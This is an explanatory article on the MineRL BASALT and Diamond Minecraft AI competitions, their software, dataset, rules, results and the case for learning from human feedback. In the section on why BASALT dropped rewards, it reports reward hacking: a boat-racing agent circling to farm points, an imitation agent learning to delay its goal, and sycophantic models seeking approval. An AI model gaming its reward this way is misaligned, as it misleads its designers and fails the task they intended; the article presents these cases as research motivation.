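# MineRL BASALT and its place in the MineRL competitions and Minecraft AI research

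## Project Malmo, the MineRL dataset and the software BASALT used

MineRL BASALT was an artificial intelligence competition held at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Teams trained programs to carry out tasks in the video game Minecraft, and the organisers gave a short written description of each task. In one task, listed in the MineRL documentation, the program starts on a plain and has to find a cave without digging down from the surface, then end the run once it is inside. People, rather than code, judged how well the programs did. The competition aimed to promote research on agents for tasks without "crisp, easily-defined reward functions", according to AIcrowd's announcement of the second edition, *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022).

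BASALT built on earlier software and data. In 2016, Microsoft released Project Malmo, which lets programs control Minecraft. In 2019, a group at Carnegie Mellon University added the MineRL dataset of recorded human play and a more convenient interface. The MineRL Diamond competitions (2019 to 2021) then used this software and data. Agents in those competitions scored points on the way to obtaining a diamond.

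### Minecraft and how programs learn to play it

Minecraft takes place in a three-dimensional world of blocks, which the game generates anew for each new start. Players can break blocks, collect them, and place them elsewhere or turn them into other items. The game has no single objective, so players set their own. Many of those goals depend on a chain of items. Tools require wood, and a wooden pickaxe can dig stone, a stone pickaxe can dig iron ore, a furnace turns the ore into iron, and an iron pickaxe can dig diamond. In *MineRL*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) counted 371 items in the full tree and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to cover it.

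An agent is a program that plays the game. Many times a second, it receives an observation, usually the picture on the screen, and returns an action, such as walking forward or turning the camera. An episode is one run from start to finish.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error. A reward function, a rule written in code, gives it points for what happens in the game, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of them. This takes a lot of practice. Guss and colleagues noted that well-known RL algorithms needed from 44 million to over 200 million frames to match people at old Atari games, and that OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 used more than 11,000 years of play. A method that needs less practice to reach a given performance is more sample-efficient. Learning is even harder in Minecraft if the only reward comes at the end of a long chain of items, because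 an agent pressing keys at random will almost never earn it and so has nothing to learn from.

Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which are recordings of what a human player saw and did at each moment. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to predict the player's next action. It needs no reward function, so it was an obvious starting point for BASALT.

### One name for a dataset, a package and a series of competitions

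The name MineRL refers to a dataset, a Python package and a set of competitions, all of which grew out of one research project at Carnegie Mellon. The dataset, MineRL-v0, contains recordings of people playing Minecraft. The package, `minerl`, lets a program start Minecraft, act in it and load those recordings. Entrants in the competitions, Diamond and BASALT, ran their agents in the package's environments, each of which is one task with its starting conditions and time limit.

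From 2019 to 2021, the software had three layers. The first was the ordinary game, and the second was Project Malmo, Microsoft's add-on that lets a program control Minecraft. The third was the `minerl` package, which wrapped Malmo in Gym, a standard interface for RL from OpenAI. Under Gym's convention, a program calls `reset` to begin an episode and then calls `step` repeatedly, each time with an action. Each `step` returns the next observation, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Any learning algorithm that follows this convention can be used with Minecraft with little extra work. The package's sample code for a BASALT house-building task uses the same loop and still has a place for the reward, although BASALT supplied no reward function.

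Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) reported in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that, besides writing the wrapper, the team fixed bugs in Malmo and added functions for faster and more efficient training. Several academic groups then asked for further extensions. The MineRL developers call the result a "fast fork" of Malmo. A fork is a separate copy of a program that its new owners develop on their own.

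The Carnegie Mellon team also used Malmo to implement the tasks for human players, so the dataset's recordings of someone chopping trees come from the same task in which an agent can later practise. A researcher can therefore train an agent on the demonstrations first and continue with RL, or compare the two approaches on the same task.

### Project Malmo

Matthew Johnson, Katja Hofmann, Tim Hutton and David Bignell built Malmo at Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues presented it at the IJCAI conference in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (2016) as a platform for tasks ranging from navigation and survival to collaboration and problem solving, and released the code as open source. Malmo consists of a modification ("mod") for the Java edition of Minecraft and code through which agents sense the game and act in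 it. Both run on Windows, Linux and Mac OS. The abstract of *Project Malmo*, a demonstration at NeurIPS the same year, lists C++, Java, C#, Python and Lua among the languages researchers could write agents in, and mentions standard data formats for exchanging tasks and recordings.

Two features of Malmo's public release mattered for what came later. Researchers could run the game faster than its normal pace, which the developers called overclocking and which is nearly essential when an agent needs millions of frames. Everyone could also use the same platform. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who had tried the private preview, complained in Microsoft's *Project Malmo, which lets researchers use Minecraft for AI research* that AI researchers tend to build their own test systems, so nobody can tell how one group's results compare with another's.

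Researchers used Malmo to study agents that follow language, carry skills from one task to the next, and remember what they have seen. Guss and colleagues wrote that these projects had made great strides, but that much of the existing research used toy tasks, with two-dimensional movement, fixed positions, or small artificial maps; very few researchers had attempted the game as people play it.

The contests on Malmo were small in the same way. In the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge of 2017, student teams built agents that had to work with a partner to catch a pig. The game was based on the "stag hunt" from game theory, in which two hunters do best by cooperating but each can settle for a smaller prize alone. The partner's behaviour was not known in advance, so the agent had to work out during play whether cooperation was worth trying. *HogRider*, the paper on the winning agent, reports 81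 teams from 26 countries. The agent's main idea was a method for identifying the partner's type of behaviour. Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche, in *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*, concluded that no approach was clearly superior, because many different ones had reached very similar scores.

MARLÖ followed in 2018, with three games for several agents at once. Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, set out the points for each:

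- **Mob Chase:** 1 point for cornering an animal together, 0.2 for giving up and leaving through an exit.
- **Build Battle:** two teams race to build a given structure, at 0.2 points for each block placed correctly and minus 0.2 for each mistake.
- **Treasure Hunt:** up to 0.5 points at a time for bringing treasure out of a dungeon, and minus 1 for everyone on the team if a member dies.

The organisers could vary the weather, the block types and the size of the playing area, and they kept the final settings secret so that nobody could tune an agent to them. A play-off tournament decided the winner. In all three games, a few lines of code can compute the score. Build Battle is the most similar to BASALT, which also had a building task, but in Build Battle the agent had a fixed blueprint and the program could check every block against it. Hofmann, Kuno, Perez-Liebana and Sharada Mohanty, who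 all worked on MARLÖ, later helped organise the first MineRL competition.

Microsoft no longer seems to maintain Malmo. On its *Project Malmo* page, Microsoft still invites researchers to use the platform, but MineRL's *Other Minecraft Interfaces* lists Malmo and two Python libraries that depend on it as unmaintained. The public code last changed in late 2023, on 12 October according to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* or on 4 December according to the index Ecosyste.ms. Microsoft had not formally archived the code as of spring 2025.

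### How the Carnegie Mellon team recorded MineRL-v0

William Guss and Brandon Houghton led the work on the MineRL dataset, with Nicholay Topin, Phillip Wang, Cayden Codel, Manuela Veloso and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. By 2020 both Guss and Houghton worked at OpenAI, which later trained the Minecraft model used in BASALT's 2022 baseline.

Good recordings of people playing a complicated game are expensive. Researchers can hire workers online to label photographs, but no comparable service existed for gameplay, so the MineRL team ran a Minecraft server and recorded the players who joined.

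1. Players found the server on the ordinary public lists of Minecraft servers.
2. On the project's web page they consented to anonymous recording. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, the proposal for the first Diamond contest, noted that Carnegie Mellon's ethics board had approved the study.
3. They installed a plugin in their own copy of the game. It recorded the packets, the small messages that pass between a player's computer and the server, and streamed them to the team's archive.
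4. They chose a task and played. The server paid them in a currency that had value only inside the game, in proportion to the reward they collected.
5. Afterwards the team's software sent the recorded packets to a Minecraft client again, in order, and the client played the session back.
6. During the playback the software saved the picture and the state of the game at each moment and added labels automatically: when each reward came, how often the player died or did nothing, when a tree fell, when something like a house went up.

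Recording packets is more trouble than recording video, but it meant that at step 5 the team could render the same session again with a different resolution, lighting or textures (the images that cover the blocks), which a video would not allow. The Diamond organisers relied on this re-rendering to test entries in a version of the game whose look no entrant had seen.

MineRL-v0 holds over 500 hours of play from 1,002 player sessions, recorded at 20 samples a second, with more than 60 million samples in total. At that rate, 60 million samples come to about 830 hours, so the 500-hour figure is best read as a minimum. The team released the data in four versions, at two resolutions and with two sets of textures. Each sample pairs a state with an action. The state consists of the image from the player's point of view, the inventory, health and level, distances to objectives, and details of any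 open menu. The action consists of key presses, mouse movement, menu clicks, and composite actions such as crafting an item.

The recordings cover six tasks with a defined goal (walking to a marked place, chopping trees, and obtaining an iron pickaxe, a diamond, cooked meat or a bed) and Survival, the open-ended mode in which most people play the game. The team deliberately wrote no reward function for Survival. Players earned currency only for time spent, because paying them for anything else would have pushed them towards goals the researchers had chosen. Guss and colleagues suggested that others could use these recordings to learn what goals people pursue when nobody tells them what to do. BASALT posed a similar problem two years later, except that it named the task.

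The original download sites for the dataset have gone offline. In June 2024 the maintainers announced that they had put copies of its main parts on Zenodo, a public research archive, according to the package notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

### First tests of the dataset

To find out how hard the tasks were and whether the recordings helped, the team tried four learning methods on the easiest ones. In Treechop, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns 1 point per unit of wood, up to 64. In Navigate, it must find a goal about 64 blocks away using a compass. The sparse version of Navigate gives 100 points only on arrival, while the dense version also rewards every step closer to the goal.

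Two of the four methods, DQN and A2C, used only RL. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, while A2C adjusts the agent's choices directly. The third, pretrained DQN, trained on the human recordings first, and the fourth was behavioural cloning. Each RL method trained for 1,500 episodes, about 12 million frames, with only ten possible actions. The scores below are averages over each method's best 100 consecutive episodes.

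| Method | Treechop | Navigate, sparse | Navigate, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.81 | 1.00 | −4.37 |
| DQN | 3.73 | 0.00 | 55.59 |
| A2C | 2.61 | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| Pretrained DQN | 4.16 | 6.00 | 94.96 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.23 | 5.57 |
| Humans | 64.00 | 100.00 | 164.00 |

After twelve million frames of practice on Treechop, a tree-cutting task, DQN did no better than an agent that pressed keys at random. The median human player got a full score, and behavioural cloning reached about two thirds of that without any practice in the game.

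Guss and colleagues concluded that methods with access to human data perform better in all tasks, which is true of the best method on each task but not of every method that used the data. On Treechop, the DQN pretrained on human recordings barely beat random play, and on dense Navigate, behavioural cloning scored a tenth of what plain DQN did. Cloning was also erratic on Treechop, with a mean score of 43.9 and a standard deviation of 31. The table supports the narrower conclusion that agents needed demonstrations to make progress where reward was hard to obtain, and that how much the demonstrations helped depended on the method. These were also the easy tasks. Obtaining a diamond is harder because chopping wood is only the first step, and the agent starts without the axe it has in Treechop.

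### The new simulator of 2022

The package went through three main versions, which the MineRL developers match to the competitions as follows.

| Version | Competitions | Minecraft release | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.7 | Diamond 2019 and 2020 | 1.11.2 | Fastest |
| 0.4.4 | Diamond 2021, BASALT 2021 | 1.11.2 | About 50% slower than 0.3.7 |
| 1.0.0 | BASALT 2022 | 1.16.5 | Slower than both earlier versions |

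The update to version 1.0.0 was by far the largest. The developers now list the package as depending directly on Minecraft rather than on Malmo's interface. They also changed what an agent sees and can do.

Under the old rules for the diamond task, an agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image and exact counts of 18 kinds of item in its inventory. If it had the materials, it could make planks in a single step by choosing the action "craft planks", and similar commands smelted iron or put a pickaxe in its hand. MineRL's *General Information* for the older version calls these actions "GUI free", meaning that the agent never had to open a menu.

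From 2022 on, the agent receives only the screen image. At 640 by 360 pixels, the image has about 56 times as many pixels as before, and the agent must read its inventory from it, as a human player does. The crafting and smelting commands are gone. The current edition of MineRL's *General Information* lists 23 keys and buttons, each either pressed or not, and one control for the camera. To make planks, the agent has to press the inventory key, recognise the screen that opens, and use the camera control as a mouse to move the pointer and put the items in the right places. Crafting therefore takes a series of small, accurate movements instead of one decision, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

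The change brought agents closer to the position of a human player, which suits a contest about lifelike tasks, but it also made earlier and later results hard to compare. The maintainers list MineRL-v0 as supported by the two older versions only, and BASALT needed new demonstrations for 2022. A slower simulator also means less practice for the same computing time. These changes made the 2022 contest harder, but AIcrowd also announced that entrants could start from models already trained on other Minecraft tasks, which made it easier. Because the controls, the picture, the game release, the recordings and the starting point all changed at once, a better or worse performance in 2022 is weak evidence on its own of whether the teams' methods had improved. The same problem affects comparisons with the Diamond results. The 2022 contest had an introductory track in which agents tried to obtain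 a diamond shovel, and an agent that failed there might have failed at the mining or only at using the menus, a mistake that agents from 2019 to 2021 could not make.

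## MineRL Diamond: a defined reward and a limited amount of practice

In all three MineRL Diamond competitions, the task was ObtainDiamond, and the main track allowed an agent only 8 million frames of practice in the game. At 20 frames a second, that is about 111 hours of play.

The organisers wanted to encourage sample efficiency because the best-known RL systems of the time needed an enormous amount of practice. In their proposal for the first contest, Guss and colleagues cited AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games of Go against itself, and AlphaStar, which used 200 years of StarCraft II play. Few research groups could afford that much computation, so few could reproduce such results or improve on them. The organisers also had in mind robots and self-driving cars, for which trials are slow and expensive and simulators were not yet accurate enough to replace them. They proposed letting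 agents learn from the human demonstrations in MineRL-v0 as well as from practice.

### The task and its rewards

In ObtainDiamond, the agent starts with an empty inventory at a random place in a newly generated world. The episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond, dies, or reaches 18,000 frames (15 minutes). Diamonds occur in only a small part of the world and are two to ten times rarer than other ores. On the way to a diamond, the agent earns points the first time it obtains each of twelve items.

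| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

An agent that gets every item up to the iron pickaxe scores 547, and adding the diamond raises the score to 1,571. The organisers made the points rise this steeply so that an agent that comes close to a diamond would rank above one that reliably collects the early items, according to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022).

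A team's score was its agent's average over 100 episodes (200 in 2020). Because the rewards rose so steeply, these averages are easy to misread. An average of about 66 could come from an agent that makes a furnace nearly every time and never gets further, or from one that makes an iron pickaxe in 12 episodes out of 100 and earns nothing in the other 88. A single diamond run in 100 episodes adds almost 16 points. An agent that always gets as far as the furnace and stone pickaxe and then stops would score 99, which is more than any winner of the main track averaged.

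### What each limit was meant to prevent

In most RL competitions, teams train agents on their own machines and submit the trained agents. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) lists three problems that tend to arise: the winner may simply have had the most hardware, nobody can check how the agent was developed, and much of its skill may come from code that a person wrote for that one game.

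The limits on practice and hardware addressed the first problem. Teams could let their agents skip frames, but every skipped frame counted towards the 8 million. In 2019, the organisers trained each final entry for six days on rented Microsoft machines. In 2020 and 2021, they allowed four days on a single graphics processor (GPU). For 2020, they chose roughly the most powerful model that a consumer might own.

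To make sure the agents had learned within those limits, the organisers did the final training themselves. In the first round, teams submitted trained agents. In the second, they submitted only their training code, which the organisers ran from random starting weights. In 2019, the organisers also deleted every file over 4 MB from the submissions so nobody could hide a trained model among the code.

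The organizers also gave the game unfamiliar textures and slightly different actions for the final training. An agent coded to find trees by a particular shade of brown would no longer find any. Teams received another set of textures in advance to test whether their methods still worked after a change.

The ban on hand-written behaviour was the hardest rule to enforce. Minecraft players know the order in which to make the tools, and could write much of it down as a script. The 2019 rules therefore forbade, for example, switching from one sub-program to another once the agent had a certain number of logs. A committee had to read the code to catch violations, which Milani and colleagues reported took more hours than expected. Teams could still fix some of the agent's actions in advance if the choice did not depend on what the agent observed. Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021) removed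 this exception in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, their proposal for the second contest. Under the 2020 rules, a team could reward its agent for curiosity in general but not for finding a particular object. A team could also let its agent learn when to switch between skills, but could not write the condition itself.

From 2020, the organisers also scrambled the inventory and the actions. An agent no longer received "three logs" or chose "craft planks". It received and returned lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, with no meaning that a person could read. To produce these codes, the organisers trained a pair of neural networks: an encoder *g*, which turns a real action into 64 numbers, and a decoder *f*, which turns the numbers back into an action. If *X* is the set of real actions and *Z* the set of all permitted lists, training minimised

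$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_X}\big[d(f(g(y)),\,y) + H(g(y),\,Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{Unif}(Z)}\big[H(f(z),\,X)\big]$$

Here *d* is the difference between an action and its decoded copy, so minimising it keeps every real action available. *H* is zero for a point inside the given set and grows as the point moves outside. The first *H* keeps the codes between −1 and 1, and the second ensures that any list the agent might try decodes to a valid action. The organisers treated the inventory the same way and changed the codes between rounds, so a team that had worked out which numbers meant "jump" could not use that knowledge in the final.

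Teams soon commonly used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the human players' scrambled actions in the dataset, and let the agent choose among the group averages. The team NoActionWasted used 150 groups. It had failed when it trained on the scrambled actions directly, and with fewer groups some rare but important actions were lost. The scrambling stopped teams from designing actions by hand, but it did not apply to the game image. Guss and colleagues acknowledged that entrants still used their knowledge of Minecraft to structure their methods, for instance by building agents that work in stages. BASALT later had looser rules.

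### Three years under the limits

| Contest | Winner | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | 61.61 |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | 39.55 |
| 2021, research track | X3 | 76.97 |

No agent obtained a diamond under these rules in any of the three years. CDS came closest in 2019, when its best episode ended just short of one.

The organisers' paper on 2020 still lists a different winner, cit-ec.de, with a score of 72.51. Kanervisto and colleagues noted a year later that the organisers had since disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules, without giving details. The disqualification affects estimates of how much harder the scrambling made the contest. Guss and colleagues compared the top nine final scores of the two years and found that the average had fallen from 25.84 to 16.42. Without cit-ec.de, the 2020 average is about 8. Some of the drop may be due to the cut in training time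 from six days to four.

All three winners split the task into stages and combined demonstrations with RL. CDS mixed recordings of human players with its agent's own experience and adjusted the proportions during training. HelloWorld trained a sub-agent for each stage, using whichever of several algorithms worked best there, and another network selected which sub-agent acted. X3, a team from Tencent AI Lab, also used a network to select among sub-agents, which learned from human players and from their own most successful attempts.

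Agents could score well by learning from demonstrations alone. The runner-up in 2019, mc_rl, scored 42.41 with an agent that had never practised in the game. Two other finalists that year submitted modified versions of standard RL methods and came eighth and ninth, with 8.25 and 7.87. Adding practice to the demonstrations still helped, since each year's winner outscored the best imitation-only entry, by a factor of about 1.5 in 2019 and about 3 in the two later years. One of the more unusual imitation entries came third in 2021. SneakySquids trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the actions of expert players. It learned faster and scored higher than similar networks that hadn't first been trained on text.

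### The same task without the limits

In 2021, the organisers added an intro track for newcomers. The task, rewards and 15-minute limit stayed the same, and the organisers still tested agents in unseen worlds. But teams could write any amount of behaviour by hand, train on any hardware for any length of time, and work with readable observations and actions.

WinOrGoHome won this track with an average score of 645.55, and its agent obtained diamonds in 21 of 100 episodes. These were the first diamonds in any MineRL competition. The team designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when a Minecraft player would know they were pointless, and added rewards of its own. It then trained the agent by RL for about 2.5 billion frames, which is roughly four years of play and over 300 times the research track's limit. Diamonds account for 215 points of the average. The other 430 or so come from earlier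 items, so the agent must have made an iron pickaxe in at least 55 of the 100 episodes.

X3 came second with a score of 442.38 and relied far more on hand-written rules. Its agent followed a fixed script for every stage except chopping trees, which it learned by imitation, and it recognised certain blocks by their colour. It made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and obtained a diamond in 10%.

Both teams also competed in the research track, where WinOrGoHome scored 22.97. Its score without the limits was 28 times as high. X3 scored about six times as high without the limits as it did in the research track.

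Kanervisto and colleagues attributed much of the gap to how rarely some important events occur. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent must craft a crafting table, put it down, look at it and choose the right command. It needs to do this only once per episode, so an RL agent gets very few chances to learn it, whereas a programmer can write it as a simple rule. The research-track agents often got stuck at this step, but the intro winner did not. Chopping a tree, by contrast, requires the agent to find one and walk up to it, which is hard to program and easier to learn.

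X3's script is fairly clean evidence for the value of domain knowledge, because hand-written crafting rules need no practice. WinOrGoHome's result is harder to interpret, since the team used both human design and a huge amount of practice, and nobody tested the two separately. One copy of the game ran at 300 frames a second at most, so the team's 2.5 billion frames would have taken a single copy more than three months. The research track was set up to exclude practice on that scale.

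### Diamonds after the competitions

Since then, several groups have reported agents that obtain diamonds, often under different conditions. In *BEDD*, a paper that released data from BASALT, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) warned that many claims to have solved ObtainDiamond depended on changes to the task. Some researchers gave the agent the full state of the game instead of a picture, some built human knowledge into the choice of actions, and some simplified how the game works. A success rate therefore means little without a description of what the agent could see and do and how much it practised.

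The best-known of the later results is Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. Dreamer gets more out of each frame by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent plays the game, and the software stores what it saw, did and earned.
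2. The world model trains on these records until it can predict the next situation and reward.
3. A second network, the actor, practises inside the predictions, about 16 steps at a time.
4. A third network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after those steps, so that the actor can also learn to pursue distant goals.

Hafner and colleagues used no human recordings and kept the algorithm settings from their other tasks. Each agent trained for 100 million frames, about twelve times the MineRL limit, on one GPU for nine days. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image, exact counts of its inventory, and its health and hunger. It had 25 actions, including one-step crafting, and earned one point for each of the same twelve items. Episodes lasted up to 30 minutes, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond.

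The researchers also made blocks break much faster. In the normal game, a player has to hold the mouse button down to break a block, which can take hundreds of frames. An untrained agent that picks one of 25 actions at random has about a 1 in 10<sup>560</sup> chance of doing this for 400 frames in a row. The researchers argued that holding a button down is not what makes Minecraft interesting for AI research. That seems reasonable, but the change still simplifies the game, and the BEDD paper asks researchers to state such simplifications clearly, as they did here.

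All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond during training, and none of the three other RL methods in the comparison did. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) adds that by the end of training the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Dreamer thus showed that an agent can discover the whole chain of items by itself, but it was far from doing so reliably.

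The *Nature* paper describes Dreamer as, to its authors' knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum (a planned sequence of easier tasks). WinOrGoHome's 2021 agent also learned by RL, and Kanervisto and colleagues don't mention any demonstrations in its training. Dreamer improved on that agent by needing far less practice and no specially designed rewards or blocked actions.

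The same group later removed most of the simplifications. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which sees only the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, including for crafting in the menus. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and the agent then practised only inside that model, never in the game itself. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the recordings, made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's designers also gave it a fixed list of subtasks that determined what it worked on next.

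| Agent | Sees | Controls | Practice in the game | Human recordings | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3, 2021 research track | Small picture, scrambled inventory | Scrambled, one-step crafting | 8 million frames | Yes | None |
| WinOrGoHome, 2021 intro track | Small picture, inventory counts | 20 hand-designed actions | 2.5 billion frames | None mentioned | 21% (15 minutes) |
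| Dreamer | Small picture, inventory counts | 25 actions, one-step crafting, fast block breaking | 100 million frames | None | 0.4% (30 minutes) |
| Dreamer 4 | Screen only | Mouse and keyboard | None | 2,541 hours | 0.7% (60 minutes) |

The rates in the last column are not directly comparable, because the agent with the highest rate had the most practice and the most help from human designers, and Dreamer 4 had by far the hardest controls. Other work differs even more from the original task. Voyager, an agent based on a language model, gets about as far through the chain of items as Dreamer, but Hafner and colleagues point out that it uses ready-made commands, one of which automatically mines a named material within 32 metres.

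By late 2026, some researchers were treating the diamond as a step toward a harder goal. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses getting a diamond as the shorter of its two test tasks, with 10 milestones. The longer task, killing the Ender Dragon, adds 14 more.

Agents still have difficulty finding a diamond when they have to search for it. *EviCraft* (2026) tested the same AI models in the same worlds under two conditions. In one, agents could use only what they had perceived. In the other, they could also use the game's data on the loaded world around them, including things hidden from view. Under the first condition, the "Flash" models (a common label for faster, cheaper versions) made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but reached a diamond in only 32% to 40%, although they usually had time left. With the game's data, they reached a diamond in 76%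 to 94% of runs, so access to hidden information alone can double an agent's success rate on this task.

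## Why BASALT removed the reward function

In the Diamond contests, a program could tell whether an agent had succeeded by looking at its inventory. BASALT's organisers wanted tasks that no such check could settle. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, the proposal for the first contest, argued for this in three steps:

1. Hand-written reward functions often miss what the designer wants, so designers need other ways to tell an agent what to do.
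2. The usual RL benchmarks are poor tests of those other ways, because the environment itself can give the goal away.
3. Researchers should therefore test them in an open world, where an agent could pursue many different goals.

The proposal calls these other ways "learning from human feedback." Feedback here means any information about what the designer wants, including demonstrations, comparisons, and corrections.

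### Rewards that miss what the designer wants

The proposal's main example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an RL agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

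Shah and colleagues blamed RL's use of the reward function as a complete definition of good behaviour in every situation, including situations the designer never thought of. They would rather treat it as evidence, possibly incomplete or wrong, of what the designer wants.

The boat example shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. OpenAI also wrote that imperfect measures often work well. Diamond's reward is an example, because an agent can score highly there only by making the tools. In CoastRunners, the researchers used the game's existing score, and a reward for progress along the course might have worked. The first premise is most convincing for tasks where the designer cares about many things and is likely to leave some out of the reward.

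Learning from people can also go wrong. In a post on reward tampering, Anthropic lists sycophancy alongside the boat race as an example of the same problem. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, so its training may have rewarded approval instead of the good answers its designers wanted.

### Benchmarks that give the goal away

Researchers usually test a method that learns from people by hiding the reward from the agent, training it on demonstrations or comparisons, and measuring how much of the hidden reward it collects. But a high score is weak evidence that the method works if an agent with no idea of the goal would also have scored well.

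The first is Atari. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. A network tried to predict what would happen next, and the agent's only reward was the size of the network's error, so the agent looked for surprises. Most of the agents' game scores went up anyway. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent learns to keep the ball in play.

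The proposal's claim that curious agents "tend to get high ground-truth reward in Atari" is stronger than the evidence. The better of the two main versions beat random play, a weak baseline, in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games the curious agents did worse than random, although in others they came close to agents trained on the real score. Burda and colleagues also pointed out a second leak. In Breakout, an agent whose only reward is one point for every moment it stays alive can get a high score. They hid the end of the episode from their agents, so the results above don't depend on this leak.

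The second example uses GAIL, an imitation method, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. In GAIL, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the expert. A common version gives the agent a reward of −log(1 − *D*). If the discriminator has learned nothing, *D* is one half for every action, and the agent gets log 2, or about 0.69, per step. According to the proposal, which cites *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), this constant reward is enough for the agent to reach 1,000 points on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score. The episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent given any constant positive reward learns to stay upright.

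However, that depends on the task. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the same kind of reward does harm when the agent is supposed to finish quickly. In their example, the expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. A trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second, and close to zero for going back from B to A. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns about 0.77. An agent that goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal earns about 1.06, so it learns to delay reaching the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias.

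The second premise therefore holds only for some benchmarks. BASALT avoids the Hopper problem almost by accident. The agent has to end each episode itself to signal that it has finished, so a constant reward would only teach it to keep the episode going until time ran out.

### An open world with many possible goals

Rohin Shah, the proposal's first author, explained the third step in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He wrote that in Pong you either hit the ball back or die, so there is hardly any goal to learn. In Minecraft, an agent could do any number of things, so it needs some information from people about which one they want. DQN's failure at Treechop is consistent with this, since playing the game did not lead the agent to useful behaviour even with points for wood.

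A reader suggested an easier fix: changing the goal of the old games, for example by asking an agent to lose at Pong or to break only bricks of a certain colour. Shah agreed that this could easily improve on the existing benchmarks, but thought the result would still be unrealistic in some way that mattered. So fixing the leaks doesn't in itself require an open world, and much of the case for Minecraft rests on realism. The BASALT tasks also contain some hints, since an agent that starts in a village with fences, gates and wheat has fewer sensible things to do than one with an empty inventory. The proposal reports no test of how well a curiosity-driven agent would do on the four tasks.

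Shah also had practical reasons. Researchers often adjust a method's settings until the hidden reward goes up, which they couldn't do on a real task without a reward. Many also use demonstrations from an RL agent trained on the true reward, and these differ from human demonstrations because people pause to think. BASALT's tasks are so hard for programs that the demonstrations almost have to come from people. A large model could also learn from the many Minecraft videos on YouTube, as OpenAI's VPT model did in 2022.

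### What the organisers hoped for

Shah and colleagues expected benefits well beyond games. They began with ordinary tasks that are hard to define, such as summarising an article. Researchers had already got good results on that task by training models to imitate human summaries and learn from human comparisons. Shah and colleagues also imagined a user who asks an assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then couldn't pay the rent. A good assistant would check with her first, but nobody can list all such situations in advance.

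The organizers also hoped to make AI easier to govern. A law can't require an AI system to be "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define those words in code. It could instead require companies to train their systems to match what a reasonable person would call fair. The proposal applies this idea to recommender systems, which companies could train to promote content that people expect to improve a user's well-being. The organizers concede in a footnote that people disagree about well-being and that the method would only match a particular person's view.

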